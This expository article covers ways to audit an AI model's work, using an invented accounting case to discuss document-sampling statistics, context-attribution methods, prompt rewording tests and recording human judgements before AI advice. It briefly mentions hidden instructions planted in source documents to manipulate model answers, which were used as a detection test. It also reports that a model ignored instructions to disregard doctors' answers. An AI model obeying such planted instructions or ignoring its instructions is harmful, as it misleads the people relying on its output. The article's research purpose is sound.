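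The recommendation on witnesses changed more. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) quotes the new test, under which witnesses would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements. The earlier proposal required the declaration from the lawyer and covered only generated content. In Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*, lawyers worry that "influenced" might cover even routine preparation and research.

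Experts would declare their use of AI in enough detail for the court and the other side to test their evidence. The committee that writes the court rules still has to act for all this to happen, but So (2026) reports in *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* that one judge has already told expert witnesses to be open about using AI.

Courts can trust a lawyer's signature partly because litigation has two sides. If a skeleton argument cites an invented case, anyone can look it up, and if it leaves out an unfavourable one, the opposing lawyer has every reason to mention it. The accountant's memo has no opposing side to challenge it. The bank knows about the default but will probably never see the memo.

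The accountant's search most resembles what lawyers call disclosure, in which each party searches its own files for documents it must show the other. In February, the Civil Justice Council saw no pressing need for a declaration in disclosure, since it knew of no dispute over AI that had required a court to intervene. But it observed that these tools sharply reduce human oversight, because people may take no part in the final search once they have tested the system.

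The recommended declaration for experts also requires more detailed records than it may seem to. Suppose the company fails, its creditors sue, and another accountant gives expert evidence after searching the same file with the same assistant. He could truthfully declare that software had picked 200 of the 10,000 documents for the model. But if the other side asked why the bank's letter wasn't among them, he could answer only if somebody had kept the details of the search.

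### Auditing a recommendation as an order to a broker

In some fields, a computer can do the checking. Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026), in *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, treat investment advice as a set of orders and test whether the client could sensibly place them. Their program doesn't need a record of how an adviser, human or AI, arrived at the advice.

The program applies fixed rules. The orders must not cost more than the available cash, for example, and must stay within a list of permitted investments. The rules on fees assume a broker who charges $2.50 for every $1,000 of an order or part of it, so the fee on an order of a dollars is

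f(a) = ⌈a / 1000⌉ × $2.50,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A client with $900 pays $2.50 for one order, but $5 for two orders of $450, so the program rejects the split. It also rejects orders below $250, because the fee would take more than 1% of the money. Finally, any fact that the adviser cites must be on a fixed list for that scenario.

Barbieri and colleagues score each adviser on validity, which is the share of runs that break no rule, and separately on how far its choices match those of a reference program. (They also measure how much the advice changes when the adviser repeats the task.) They built 120 scenarios and ran five simulated advisers on each of them five times, which gave 3,000 outputs:

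| Simulated adviser | Valid runs | Agreement with reference |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rules | 100% | 92% |
| Picks the reference's investments but splits orders | 58% | 94% |
| Changes its picks from run to run | 95% | 32% |
| Cites unsupported facts | 67% | 92% |
| Overspends | 50% | 68% |

The adviser that agreed most with the reference broke a rule in 42% of its runs. A reviewer who compared only its choice of investments with the reference would have passed all of those runs. The researchers designed four of these advisers to go wrong, so the figures show that advice can look right and still be unusable, but not how often this happens in practice.

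Barbieri and colleagues then tested two leading models of the time, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 24 scenarios that made the fees awkward to work out. With basic instructions, 60% of GPT-5.5's runs and 53% of Opus 4.8's were valid. Spelling out the rules in words made little difference (58% and 57%), but supplying the fee arithmetic raised the figures to 100% and 99%. GPT-5.5 had been getting the sums wrong, while Opus 4.8 had often given no amounts at all. The researchers found this remedy by changing the instructions and rerunning the models, without using a log of either model's reasoning.

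Advice can follow the rule on cited facts and still leave out a decisive fact, which is also the weakness of the accountant's twelve citations. But other rules catch omissions. In one example, the investment with the highest quality score, 90, would have raised an already large part of the portfolio from 23.0% to 30.7% of the total. The program instead chose an industrial company with a score of 84. It compared each candidate with the whole portfolio, so it would have found the problem even if the adviser had never mentioned it.

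### Twelve correct citations

Suppose the accountant follows the advice to check her sources. She compares all twelve documents with the memo, finds no error and signs, but she still hasn't read the default notice.

Her checks showed that the memo's statements about the twelve documents are true. But the conclusion that the company can probably keep trading also depends on the rest of the file containing no serious bad news, and none of the citations supports that. Someone who took "check every claim" literally would have refused to pass the memo.

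Checking what the assistant surfaced can sometimes reveal what it missed. In an example from the FRC's 2025 guidance, a tool flags some entries in a company's accounts because their amounts are unusual for their descriptions. The auditors find that the amounts are correct, so they suspect other entries with the same description, which the tool had not flagged. They discover that the company had recorded the descriptions wrongly. Similarly, one of the accountant's twelve documents might mention "the bank's letter of 3 February", and she could ask to see it. If none of them mentions a document she hasn't seen, she has no lead to follow.

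A fixed rule would be more dependable. The firm could require written confirmation from every lender that the company is not in default before anyone signs such a memo. An honest reply from the bank would have exposed the problem however badly the assistant had searched. Such a rule costs little and is probably the best argument for checking only the advice. But it works only for dangers that somebody has foreseen, and the next company may fail because its largest customer has cancelled a contract.

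She could guard against the unforeseen by reading everything, as the auditor does with the board minutes. A year's board minutes might take her a day or two. The company's file is 150 million tokens, or roughly 110 million words, and at 250 words a minute she would need more than four years of full-time work to read it. Even if she spent only two minutes on each document, she would need over eight weeks, and she might well miss a default notice on the third page of a letter.

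The firm could instead use the assistant only for tasks where an omission wouldn't be serious. For example, the assistant could sort invoices while the accountant read all the bank's letters. The accountant would then have found the notice, provided the company had filed it with the other letters. But the firm would lose the assistant's help with the large, important searches that people do badly, and it would have to know in advance which documents were important.

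Without the assistant, the accountant would not have read all 10,000 documents either. She might have read 300 and missed the letter too. In its 2026 guidance, the FRC accepts that a firm may tolerate more faults in a tool's output if using the tool still carries less overall risk than the alternatives. To compare those risks, the firm would need to know how often the assistant misses something like the bank's letter. Checking citations won't show this, so somebody would have to examine a sample of the documents the assistant left out.

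## The case for testing what was left out and rerunning the work

A log and a set of checked citations both describe a single run of the assistant. Advocates of testing argue that nobody can detect omission or influence from one run, because both involve a comparison. An auditor has to compare the memo with the rest of the file to see that it omitted the default notice. To find out whether a hopeful question led to a hopeful memo, the auditor has to ask a plainer question and compare the two memos. Similarly, a patient's notes may record that she took a drug and recovered, but it takes a trial with untreated patients to show whether the drug helped.

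The accountant can also run tests before she signs, whereas a log would only have given her a list of the 9,800 excluded documents. She can read some of those documents, withhold evidence from the model to see whether the memo changes, or rephrase the question.

### Sampling the excluded documents

Litigation lawyers have tested their disclosure searches this way for more than a decade. They are looking for documents that answer the other side's requests, which are called responsive documents in the United States. There may be millions of documents to search, so lawyers let software set most of them aside, a practice known as technology-assisted review. People then read a random sample of the discards to estimate how many responsive documents the software missed.

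*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 law journal article by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, defines the two measures that matter most here. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search found. The elusion rate is the share of excluded documents that were relevant. Three of the article's five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software.

Suppose a colleague of the accountant reads the 200 documents that the search gave the model and judges 120 of them relevant to whether the company can keep trading. She then reads 1,000 documents drawn at random from the 9,800 that the search excluded, and finds 5 relevant ones:

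- elusion rate = 5 / 1,000 = 0.5%
- estimated relevant documents missed = 0.5% × 9,800 = 49
- estimated recall = 120 / (120 + 49) = 71%

The same search can have an elusion rate of 0.5%, which sounds excellent, and a recall of 71%, which sounds much worse. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, and it is low here because the discarded pile is huge and mostly irrelevant. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search found. Ahmadia and colleagues warn that people often treat one as the inverse of the other and would take 0.5% elusion to mean 99.5% recall.

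The estimate is also rough, because it depends on only five documents. A 95% confidence interval, which is a range calculated by a method that captures the true figure in 95% of samples, puts the elusion rate between about 0.16% and 1.16%, or between 16 and 114 missed documents, and recall between 51% and 88%. In a similar example from Ahmadia and colleagues, with 500,000 documents, reviewers sample 1,500 of the discards and find 10 responsive ones, which gives a recall of 67% and an interval from 41% to 83%. They consider such wide intervals unavoidable when relevant documents are rare. Reading four times as many documents would roughly halve the width, but the accountant's colleague has already spent 33 hours reading the first thousand at two minutes each.

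Those 33 hours would probably not have turned up the bank's letter. A sample of 1,000 from 9,800 documents has about a 10% chance of including any particular one, and she would have to read 9,310 to raise that chance to 95%. Even a sample with no relevant documents would prove little. By a rule of thumb called the rule of three, if a random sample of n documents contains none of a certain kind, one can be 95% confident that such documents make up less than about 3/n of the full set. For a sample of 1,000 that is 0.3%, so as many as 29 of the 9,800 documents could still be relevant.

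Recall also counts every document equally. If the search had found 168 of the 169 relevant documents and missed only the default notice, its recall would have been over 99%.

Sampling therefore measures how often a search fails but seldom finds a single decisive document. A firm can still use the rate to compare the assistant with human reviewers, who missed between 20% and 75% of relevant documents in a 2011 study cited by Ahmadia and colleagues. The five documents in the sample may be more useful than the rate. If three are letters from lenders, the accountant has a good reason to read all the lenders' letters.

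She could also sample some parts of the file more heavily from the start, which statisticians call stratified sampling. If 300 of the excluded documents came from banks and other lenders, her colleague could read all 300 and pick another 700 from across the rest of the file. That would have found the notice, but only because somebody had guessed where the bad news might be.

### A perfect score for a poor search

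A sample can mislead if it is drawn from the wrong set of documents. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave LLP published a comparison of two ways to review about 45,000 documents from a public archive on opioids. In one, a generative AI tool from Relativity classified each document. In the other, 24 people read documents ranked by software, and their decisions trained the software as they worked. An expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection without knowing how either method had classified them.

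Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the AI review found 88% of the responsive documents, while the human team found 64%. The team's own quality check had put its recall at 100%. The AI flagged more documents that weren't responsive, but it needed 18 hours of one lawyer's time, compared with 1,123 hours for the team.

That check sampled only the documents that the ranking software had never shown to a reviewer, and it found nothing responsive. The responsive documents that the team missed were ones that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example in which this kind of error cuts estimated recall from 76% to 37% once the sample also includes documents that people have read. Similarly, in the accountant's case, her colleague's sample of the 9,800 could not reveal anything that went wrong with the 188 documents that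 the model received and didn't cite.

The expert also revised some of his own judgements. When the researchers showed him the AI's reasons for disagreeing with him, he changed ten documents from not responsive to responsive and moved six more to "borderline". He had originally found 73 responsive documents in the sample, so by his own later view he had missed at least 10 of 83. Cameron points out that the researchers didn't try to change his mind about any of the 73, and that no second expert checked whether the AI had corrected him or merely persuaded him.

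To guard against this, Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that reviewers first judge the sample without knowing what the software decided. Reviewers can then look at the disagreements, but they should log every judgement they change.

### What American courts require

Courts disagree about how much of this testing the other side may see. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided on 30 June 2026, LinkedIn used 25 search strings to narrow its files to 204,444 documents and let Relativity's AI tool decide which of those were responsive, while people checked samples of its decisions. Judge Laurel Beeler refused the plaintiffs' request for the elusion estimates. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, the case's order on electronic documents required LinkedIn to disclose only that it was using such a tool. The judge would have allowed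 questions about the search only if the plaintiffs had identified a specific gap in the documents they received.

As ComplexDiscovery observes, this puts the plaintiffs in an awkward position because only the party that holds the discards can measure elusion. The accountant has the whole file and can run the test herself. If the company fails and its creditors sue, the creditors would be in the plaintiffs' position, although the bank's own copy of the default notice would show the kind of specific gap that Judge Beeler wanted.

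Two days later, a court in the same district took a more open approach in the Federal Trade Commission's case against Uber, ordering the company to hand over a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked as not responsive, as Berman, Ghavi and colleagues report in *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (2026). In two earlier groups of lawsuits, over insulin prices and over assaults on Uber passengers, judges rejected plans to sample only the unread documents and required samples from every pile, according to ACEDS. Parties still often dispute the method. In a *Joint Status Report* (2026) filed in July, the parties to litigation involving the company Zelis disagreed about how to validate both the search terms and the software.

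Some litigants agree to test the documents that AI excludes. In *James v. Cerebras*, a copyright case, both sides accepted unusually strict terms in July 2026, which are listed in eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). Anyone who uses AI to select documents must disclose every prompt, and any later change to a prompt within three business days. They must also sample the excluded documents at 95% confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points. If the elusion rate exceeds 3%, the parties must discuss it and take corrective measures.

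In *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, Twigger admits that she would never have agreed to this. She calculates that a margin of error of two points instead of the more usual five makes the sample about six times as large. The standard formula, which assumes the case that needs the largest sample, gives about 2,400 documents instead of 385.

The 3% limit on elusion is much less strict than it looks, and it means little unless one also knows how common relevant documents are. Applied to the accountant's 9,800 excluded documents, it would allow the search to miss 294 relevant ones. Since the search found 120, its recall would then be 29%. Redgrave's human team missed more than a third of the responsive documents, yet it would have been close to the limit, because the documents it missed made up only about 2.6% of the collection.

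The lawyers Robey-Phillips and Solinger welcomed the LinkedIn decision. In *Generative AI Does Not Eliminate Discovery Burden* (2026), they still advise companies to record the tool, their decisions about how to use it and their quality checks as the work proceeds, in case they have to produce this information later.

### Removing a document and running the model again

Lawyers can calculate recall because every document is marked relevant or not relevant. Cameron notes that nobody has such an answer key for a summary or a chronology. The accountant's memo is more like those. Recall also doesn't show what the model did with the 200 documents it received, including the 188 it didn't cite.

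An obvious experiment is to remove one document, run the model again and see what changes, which researchers call leave-one-out. They usually measure the change with probabilities instead of comparing two memos by eye. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, so software can calculate how likely the model was to write a given sentence from a given set of documents. Call the sentence R, the documents C and the question Q. The influence of document i on the sentence is then

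log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without i, Q).

A large drop in probability means that the model relied on the document.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the sources that cause a model to write a statement from those that support it. Suppose the bank's letter says that it will review the overdraft in March, and the model misreads this and writes that the overdraft runs until March. A reader checking citations would find no support for the sentence and might think the model had invented it. A removal test could lead the reader to the line the model misread.

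Leave-one-out is slow, because 200 documents require 200 extra runs. ContextCite needs fewer:

1. The software makes many random selections of the sources, with each source in or out on the toss of a coin.
2. For each selection, it calculates the probability that the model would write the original sentence.
3. It fits a formula that predicts this probability, on a log-odds scale, by adding up a weight for each source that is present. The fitting method (known as LASSO) pushes most of the weights to zero, because a sentence usually depends on only a few sources.
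4. Each source's weight is its influence score.

In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. The researchers also hid instructions in the source material to manipulate the model's answers, and ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

A hidden instruction is an easy target, since nothing else in the material has the same effect. Business files repeat themselves. Suppose the bank's letter and the board minutes both say, correctly, that the overdraft runs until next March. With invented figures, the model might behave like this:

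| Documents the model receives | Probability that it writes the sentence |
|---|---|
| Letter and minutes | 95% |
| Letter only | 94% |
| Minutes only | 94% |
| Neither | 5% |

Removing either the letter or the minutes alone lowers the probability by one percentage point. A reviewer who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although the sentence depends entirely on having at least one of them.

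Random selections handle two copies of a fact better. About a quarter of the runs leave out both, so the software can detect the drop and gives each document about half the credit. But if five documents state the fact, only one run in 32 leaves out all five. Each document makes a difference only when the other four are absent, which happens in one run in 16, so it gets roughly a sixteenth of the credit and may look unimportant.

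In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how common such copies are in test questions about long documents. They were most common in questions about financial reports, where 14 of 26 had a second copy of a needed fact. The researchers then hid parts of the documents from four models. When a copy was available, 41% to 56% of each model's correct answers stayed correct without the official source, but failed once the researchers hid every copy they knew of. These percentages come from only 25 to 32 questions per model, but the pattern was the same in all four.

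Yuan and colleagues recommend removing all copies of a fact together, which shows whether the answer depends on the fact but not which copy the model used. That would be enough for most audits. The accountant needs to know that her conclusion depends on the overdraft being available until March, so that she can confirm it with the bank. Whether the model took the date from the letter or the minutes hardly matters. The hard part is finding all the copies in a file of 10,000 documents.

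The model's memory can hide a document's influence in much the same way. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) shows that a passage can support an answer and still get a low score because the model already learned the same information in training. This is unlikely with a private letter from a bank, but quite likely with accounting rules or the published results of a well-known company.

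*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested how well removal scores reveal where a claim came from, with discouraging results. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models. ContextCite, tested on one of them, scored 0.51.

Researchers have proposed several refinements. *TracLLM* (2025) discusses Shapley values, a method from game theory. The software adds documents one at a time in many random orders and averages the difference each one makes. Five copies of a fact would then each get a fifth of the credit, which is fairer than a sixteenth. But *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that the full calculation is feasible only for a small number of documents. *AttriBoT* (2024) saves time by using a smaller model as a stand-in, but the resulting scores match the real model's less closely.

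Assistants that work in many steps are even harder to audit, because a sentence in the memo may come from a note the model wrote earlier, which itself came from an earlier search. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence back through such a chain one step at a time. When it uses ContextCite, each step takes 64 runs over the conversation.

These methods remove documents the model had, so they can't test the effect of the default notice, which it never had. A reviewer who later gets the notice from the bank could add it to the 200 documents and rerun the model. If the new memo warned of a default, the old one lacked that warning because the search missed the notice. If the new memo were just as optimistic, finding the notice wouldn't have been enough to warn the accountant.

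### Changing the question

Before she signs, the accountant can look for documents like the notice more quickly by searching again in different words, such as "notice of default". Ten searches for signs of trouble would take minutes and would probably be better at finding a single decisive document than a week spent reading a random sample. The gain may be limited if every search uses the same ranking model, as Kim and colleagues found with their search agents.

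Rewording can also test framing. Suppose the company's largest customer may not renew its contract. The company's directors want a reassuring memo, and the accountant has adopted their wording: "Please confirm that the company can keep trading for twelve months." A reviewer runs that request 20 times. She also runs a neutral version 20 times: "Assess whether the company can keep trading for twelve months." She then counts the memos that mention the customer:

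| Wording | Mentions the risk | Omits the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 14 | 6 |
| As the client wished | 5 | 15 |

Fisher's exact test measures how easily luck could produce such a difference. Nineteen of the 40 memos mention the risk. If the wording had no effect, those 19 would be scattered at random between the two groups. About one in a hundred of the possible arrangements would be at least as lopsided as 14 to 5 in either direction (p ≈ 0.01), so luck is a poor explanation.

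The reviewer needs many runs because models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different memos. If the risk appears in 70% of memos written from the neutral wording, then about 42% of the time, only one of two such memos will include it (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). She would therefore learn very little from trying each wording once and seeing the risk disappear. Repeating the neutral wording gives her a baseline for how much the memos vary when nobody has changed anything.

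She also has to decide in advance which risks to count. If she compares 20 risks and the wording affects none of them, she should still expect about one result with p below 0.05. A common correction is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons. Here that gives 0.0025, and the result for the customer would no longer pass.

Even a clear result describes a tendency across many memos, and the accountant relied on only one. Suppose that memo left out the customer. At the rates in the table, 75 of every 100 memos with the client's wording would omit the risk, compared with 30 of every 100 with the neutral wording. The client's wording therefore accounts for at least 45 of the 75 omissions, or 60%. The reviewer could say the wording was probably responsible, but she couldn't be sure. The percentages are also uncertain, because they come from only 20 runs of each kind, and the calculation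 assumes that the firm can still run the assistant as it was when it produced the memo.

Reviewers can also test whether the order of the evidence matters by shuffling the 200 documents before each run. If the customer's contract affects the memo mainly when it comes near the top, its position matters as well as its content. There is some reason to expect this. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that models answered questions better when given only the most relevant sentences from the material, so the surrounding text can affect how well a model uses a piece of evidence. This also complicates removal tests, because removing a document shortens the material and moves everything after it.

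A reviewer can also give the work to a different model. Where the two memos disagree, she knows which documents to read, but not which memo is right. The opioid expert's changes of mind suggest that a fluent second opinion may persuade her even when it is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. The second model should search the whole file itself, because if it receives only the same 200 documents, it will miss the default notice too.

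All of these tests depend on what the reviewer compares the memo with, and no choice is entirely neutral. If asked to "List everything that could stop the company trading", the tool might mention the customer in all 20 runs. Its answers to "Assess whether the company can keep trading" would then look too hopeful by comparison, even though that wording seems fair. An accountant could argue that she had asked for a balanced view, not a list of dangers, but the directors could say the same of their own wording.

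The neutral wording could sensibly come from the professional standard the accountant has to meet, since that standard sets the question she was supposed to answer. Several people could also write their own versions, to show whether the result depends on one person's phrasing. Ahmadia and colleagues' advice on document review also applies here. The reviewer should write down the plan before she starts, and whoever counts the mentions shouldn't know which wording produced which memo.

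In litigation, the other side can propose its own alternatives to the original question if it knows what that question was. The Cerebras agreement guarantees that it will, and in May 2026 a Connecticut court ordered a party to produce the prompts its expert had used, as Favro reports in *Court Issues Production Order for AI Search Prompts*. An accounting firm reviewing its own work has no opponent to object to its choice of baseline. If the firm chooses the neutral wording after seeing the results, it can probably find one that makes the original memo look fair.

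## The case for recording the professional's view before and after the AI's

Sampling, removing documents and rewording the question all test the assistant's work. But the client acts on the accountant's judgement, and these tests don't show how much the assistant's memo changed it. Suppose two accountants sign the same conclusion, that the company can probably keep trading. One thought so before she opened the memo. The other had serious doubts after working on the forecasts, until the memo reassured her. Their files look the same, even though the memo changed only the second accountant's view.

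Some people would therefore centre the record on the professional's own view. The accountant would write down her view before she opens the memo, and again afterwards. Like the reworded search, her first view is only available for a short time, because she can't unread the memo. People are also often poor judges of what shaped their opinions.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and found that 20 asked participants to decide once before the advice and once after it. Without the first decision, a researcher can't tell whether someone followed the AI or already agreed with it.

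The influence can be large, even on experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Someone who later read a mistaken rating could not have told whether the radiologist would have made the same mistake without the suggestion.

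### Four stages of a judgement

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) sets out a procedure for accountants called the Adaptive Collaboration Protocol. In one example, which is very close to the invented case, an auditor must decide whether there is substantial doubt that an American public company can stay in business. The AI extracts evidence about the company's loan conditions, its forecasts and its letters from regulators, and the auditor decides what is relevant. The AI then uses checked calculation tools to work out ratios and test what happens if things go badly, while the auditor judges whether management's assumptions are realistic.

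The auditor makes the final judgement in four recorded stages, with the AI arguing against her. Here they are with invented entries for the accountant:

| Stage | What the record must contain | The accountant's entry |
|---|---|---|
| A. Independent estimate | Her conclusion, the main evidence for it and her confidence from 0 to 100 | 30% chance that the company fails within the year, judging by the forecasts and last year's accounts; confidence 60 |
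| B. AI output | A proposed conclusion, a source for each claim, and a list of missing information and open assumptions | 10% chance of failure; twelve citations; assumes that the overdraft continues |
| C. Verification | Answers to three questions | See below |
| D. Conclusion | Everything above, with a signed final view | 15% chance of failure; the company can probably keep trading |

The software would hide the AI's output until she had finished stage A. In stage C, she would answer three questions:

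1. How far does she agree with the AI's recommendation, on a scale from 1 to 7?
2. What evidence did she consult that the AI did not, or the AI that she did not?
3. Where does her reasoning differ from the AI's?

If the professional disputes a claim or finds no support for it, she must record an exception. She can't close the file until she has resolved each exception, accepted it with a reason, or withheld her decision. The protocol also forbids calling a model's stated confidence calibrated unless tests on separate cases have shown that it is.

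Nobody has yet shown that accountants reach better judgements this way, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. They tested some of the rules in software. One program checked whether the stages came in the right order and was correct on all 26 invented sequences. Another was correct on all 33 invented records, 31 of which had deliberate faults. Two people with accounting backgrounds also sorted 20 invented descriptions of accounting work. They agreed on the type of task in all 20 descriptions, and on whether the task mainly required handling information or weighing it up in 18.

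An incorrect record can also pass the software's checks. In a later version, the researchers wrote a claim about one accounting figure but filled in the reference fields for another. The program accepted the record because the fields matched each other.

Huang and colleagues outline a trial with four groups of professionals. Because everyone in it would write down an independent estimate, the trial could show whether the verification questions help, but not whether stage A does.

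### Measuring how far she moved

With two views on file, a reviewer can calculate how far the accountant moved. The usual measure comes from judge-advisor research, in which one person, the "judge", receives advice from another and decides what to do with it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how researchers have carried this set-up over to AI advice. The weight of advice is

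(final − initial) / (advice − initial).

The accountant began at 30%, the assistant advised 10% and she ended at 15%:

(15 − 30) / (10 − 30) = −15 / −20 = 0.75.

She moved three quarters of the way to the assistant's figure. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored it, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it completely. The weight would be negative if she had moved away from the advice.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that people give advice a weight of about 0.3 on average, meaning they move 30% of the way towards it. In one study of general practitioners who used AI to assess cancer risk, the average was 0.54. A weight of about 0.5 is generally sensible if the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. The accountant's 0.75 is therefore high, but it isn't necessarily a mistake, because the assistant's model had 200 documents and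 she may have read only 30. But if the 200 included her 30, the model's advice was partly based on evidence she had already used.

The measure is unstable when the two sides nearly agree. If she had started at 11% and ended at 15%, her weight of advice would be 4 / −1 = −4, although she had moved only four percentage points. Researchers often cut such values off at 0 or 1, which can hide real movements away from the advice or beyond it. If she had started at exactly 10%, the AI's own figure, the formula would divide by zero. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the same point about yes-or-no decisions, where reliance can't be inferred if the person and the AI agreed from the start. Agreement can still affect the work, because an accountant who finds her own 10% in the memo may stop reading, when another hour might have led her to the bank's letters.

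### What 0.75 leaves out

The weight of advice doesn't show why she changed her view. She may have learned something new from the memo, for example that the overdraft runs until March. The memo's wording may also have reassured her, for example by describing the eleven months of cash in hopeful terms.

A third entry could help separate these effects. She could write down her view, revise it after reading the twelve cited documents, and revise it again after reading the memo. If she went from 30% to 18% and then to 15%, the documents would account for most of the change.

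*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with shoppers. In the study, 278 people rated four Amazon products on a five-point scale, first from the description alone, then after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and finally after reading whichever they hadn't yet seen. The summary moved ratings about 0.9 points towards its own verdict when it came before the reviews, but about 0.4 when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more.

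Choosing a camera for a friend is very different from giving professional advice, but if the result carries over, the accountant should read the documents before the memo. The split between documents and wording would also depend partly on which she read first, so her 12 points and 3 points would not be pure measures of either.

A weight of 0.75 also doesn't show whether she moved in the right direction. Rosbach and colleagues could check this because their task had known answers. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI made them more accurate overall. But in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert whose first estimate was on the right side of an important threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. None of the experts repeated the task without the AI, so some of those changes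 may be ordinary variation between attempts.

The accountant has to wait a year for her answer, and even then it won't settle much. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. Lower scores are better:

| Outcome | Score for her first view (30%) | Score for her final view (15%) |
|---|---|---|
| Company fails | 0.49 | 0.72 |
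| Company survives | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The memo made her forecast worse if the company fails and better if it survives. But a company with a true 15% chance of failure will sometimes fail, so one result can't show which forecast was more reasonable. A firm that kept both forecasts for several hundred companies could compare their average scores and learn whether the assistant was helping its accountants.

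The most serious gap is evidence that neither the accountant nor the assistant saw. She reached 30% and it reached 10%, both without the default notice. Comparing her evidence with the assistant's, as the second verification question asks her to do, would not reveal the notice because neither set includes it.

Stage A could be more useful if she also wrote down what she expected to find. Before opening the memo, she might write, "Depends on the bank's support. Check for any letters about a breach." If the memo then omitted the bank's letters, she could see from her note that something was missing. The protocol doesn't require this, and nobody appears to have tested it in accounting, but it would take only a few minutes.

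### Does committing first improve the judgement?

Supporters hope that writing down a view will also make people think harder about the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this early on with 199 members of the public. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked out the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it. On the questions where the AI was wrong, the results were:

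| Condition | Followed the AI's wrong choice | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the suggestion immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Had to answer first, wait or click | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The obstacles reduced blind agreement, but people with no AI still did much better on these questions. Over all the questions, people who met an obstacle were about as accurate as those who saw the suggestion immediately (57% and 56%). The three obstacles didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than a short wait. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions.

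The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with help from GPT-4, now an old model. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group wrote down their own answers, gave them to the AI along with the case, and could then revise them.

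The doctors who saw the AI first scored 85%, and those who committed to an answer first scored 82%. Chance could explain the difference, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. The doctors who saw the AI first did better by 9 points on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. Committing first added 57 seconds to the roughly ten and a half minutes spent on each case, though this difference could also be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the time difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant.

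However, only the doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis left a record of what it changed. The analysis raised their average score from 75% to 82%. Their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

The trial also showed that the model was sometimes influenced by the doctors' answers, despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of cases where the doctor had committed first, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, this happened in 3% of cases. An accounting firm should therefore keep the accountant's 30% away from the assistant until the memo is finished. Otherwise the assistant may shift towards her estimate before she sees its advice, and the weight of advice will mean very little.

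Results elsewhere are mixed. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, found this benefit but didn't measure what caused it. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three measures of this kind failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Raees and Papangelis count such measures among the few that tend to help, though 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used participants without relevant expertise.

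On this evidence, a firm that wants to know how its AI assistant affects its accountants' opinions has good reason to record their views before they see the assistant's, but much less reason to expect that recording them will improve those opinions.

### When the first view gets in the way

An early view can itself become an anchor. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes people rejecting correct AI suggestions on some questions about long texts, apparently because they had formed a strong opinion on first reading. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's, even after the researchers controlled for which answer was right. That analysis covered only 27 people, and confidence may not have been the cause. Still, an accountant who has written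 "30%, confidence 90" may be reluctant to change it an hour later. Huang and colleagues list this among the possible harms of their protocol.

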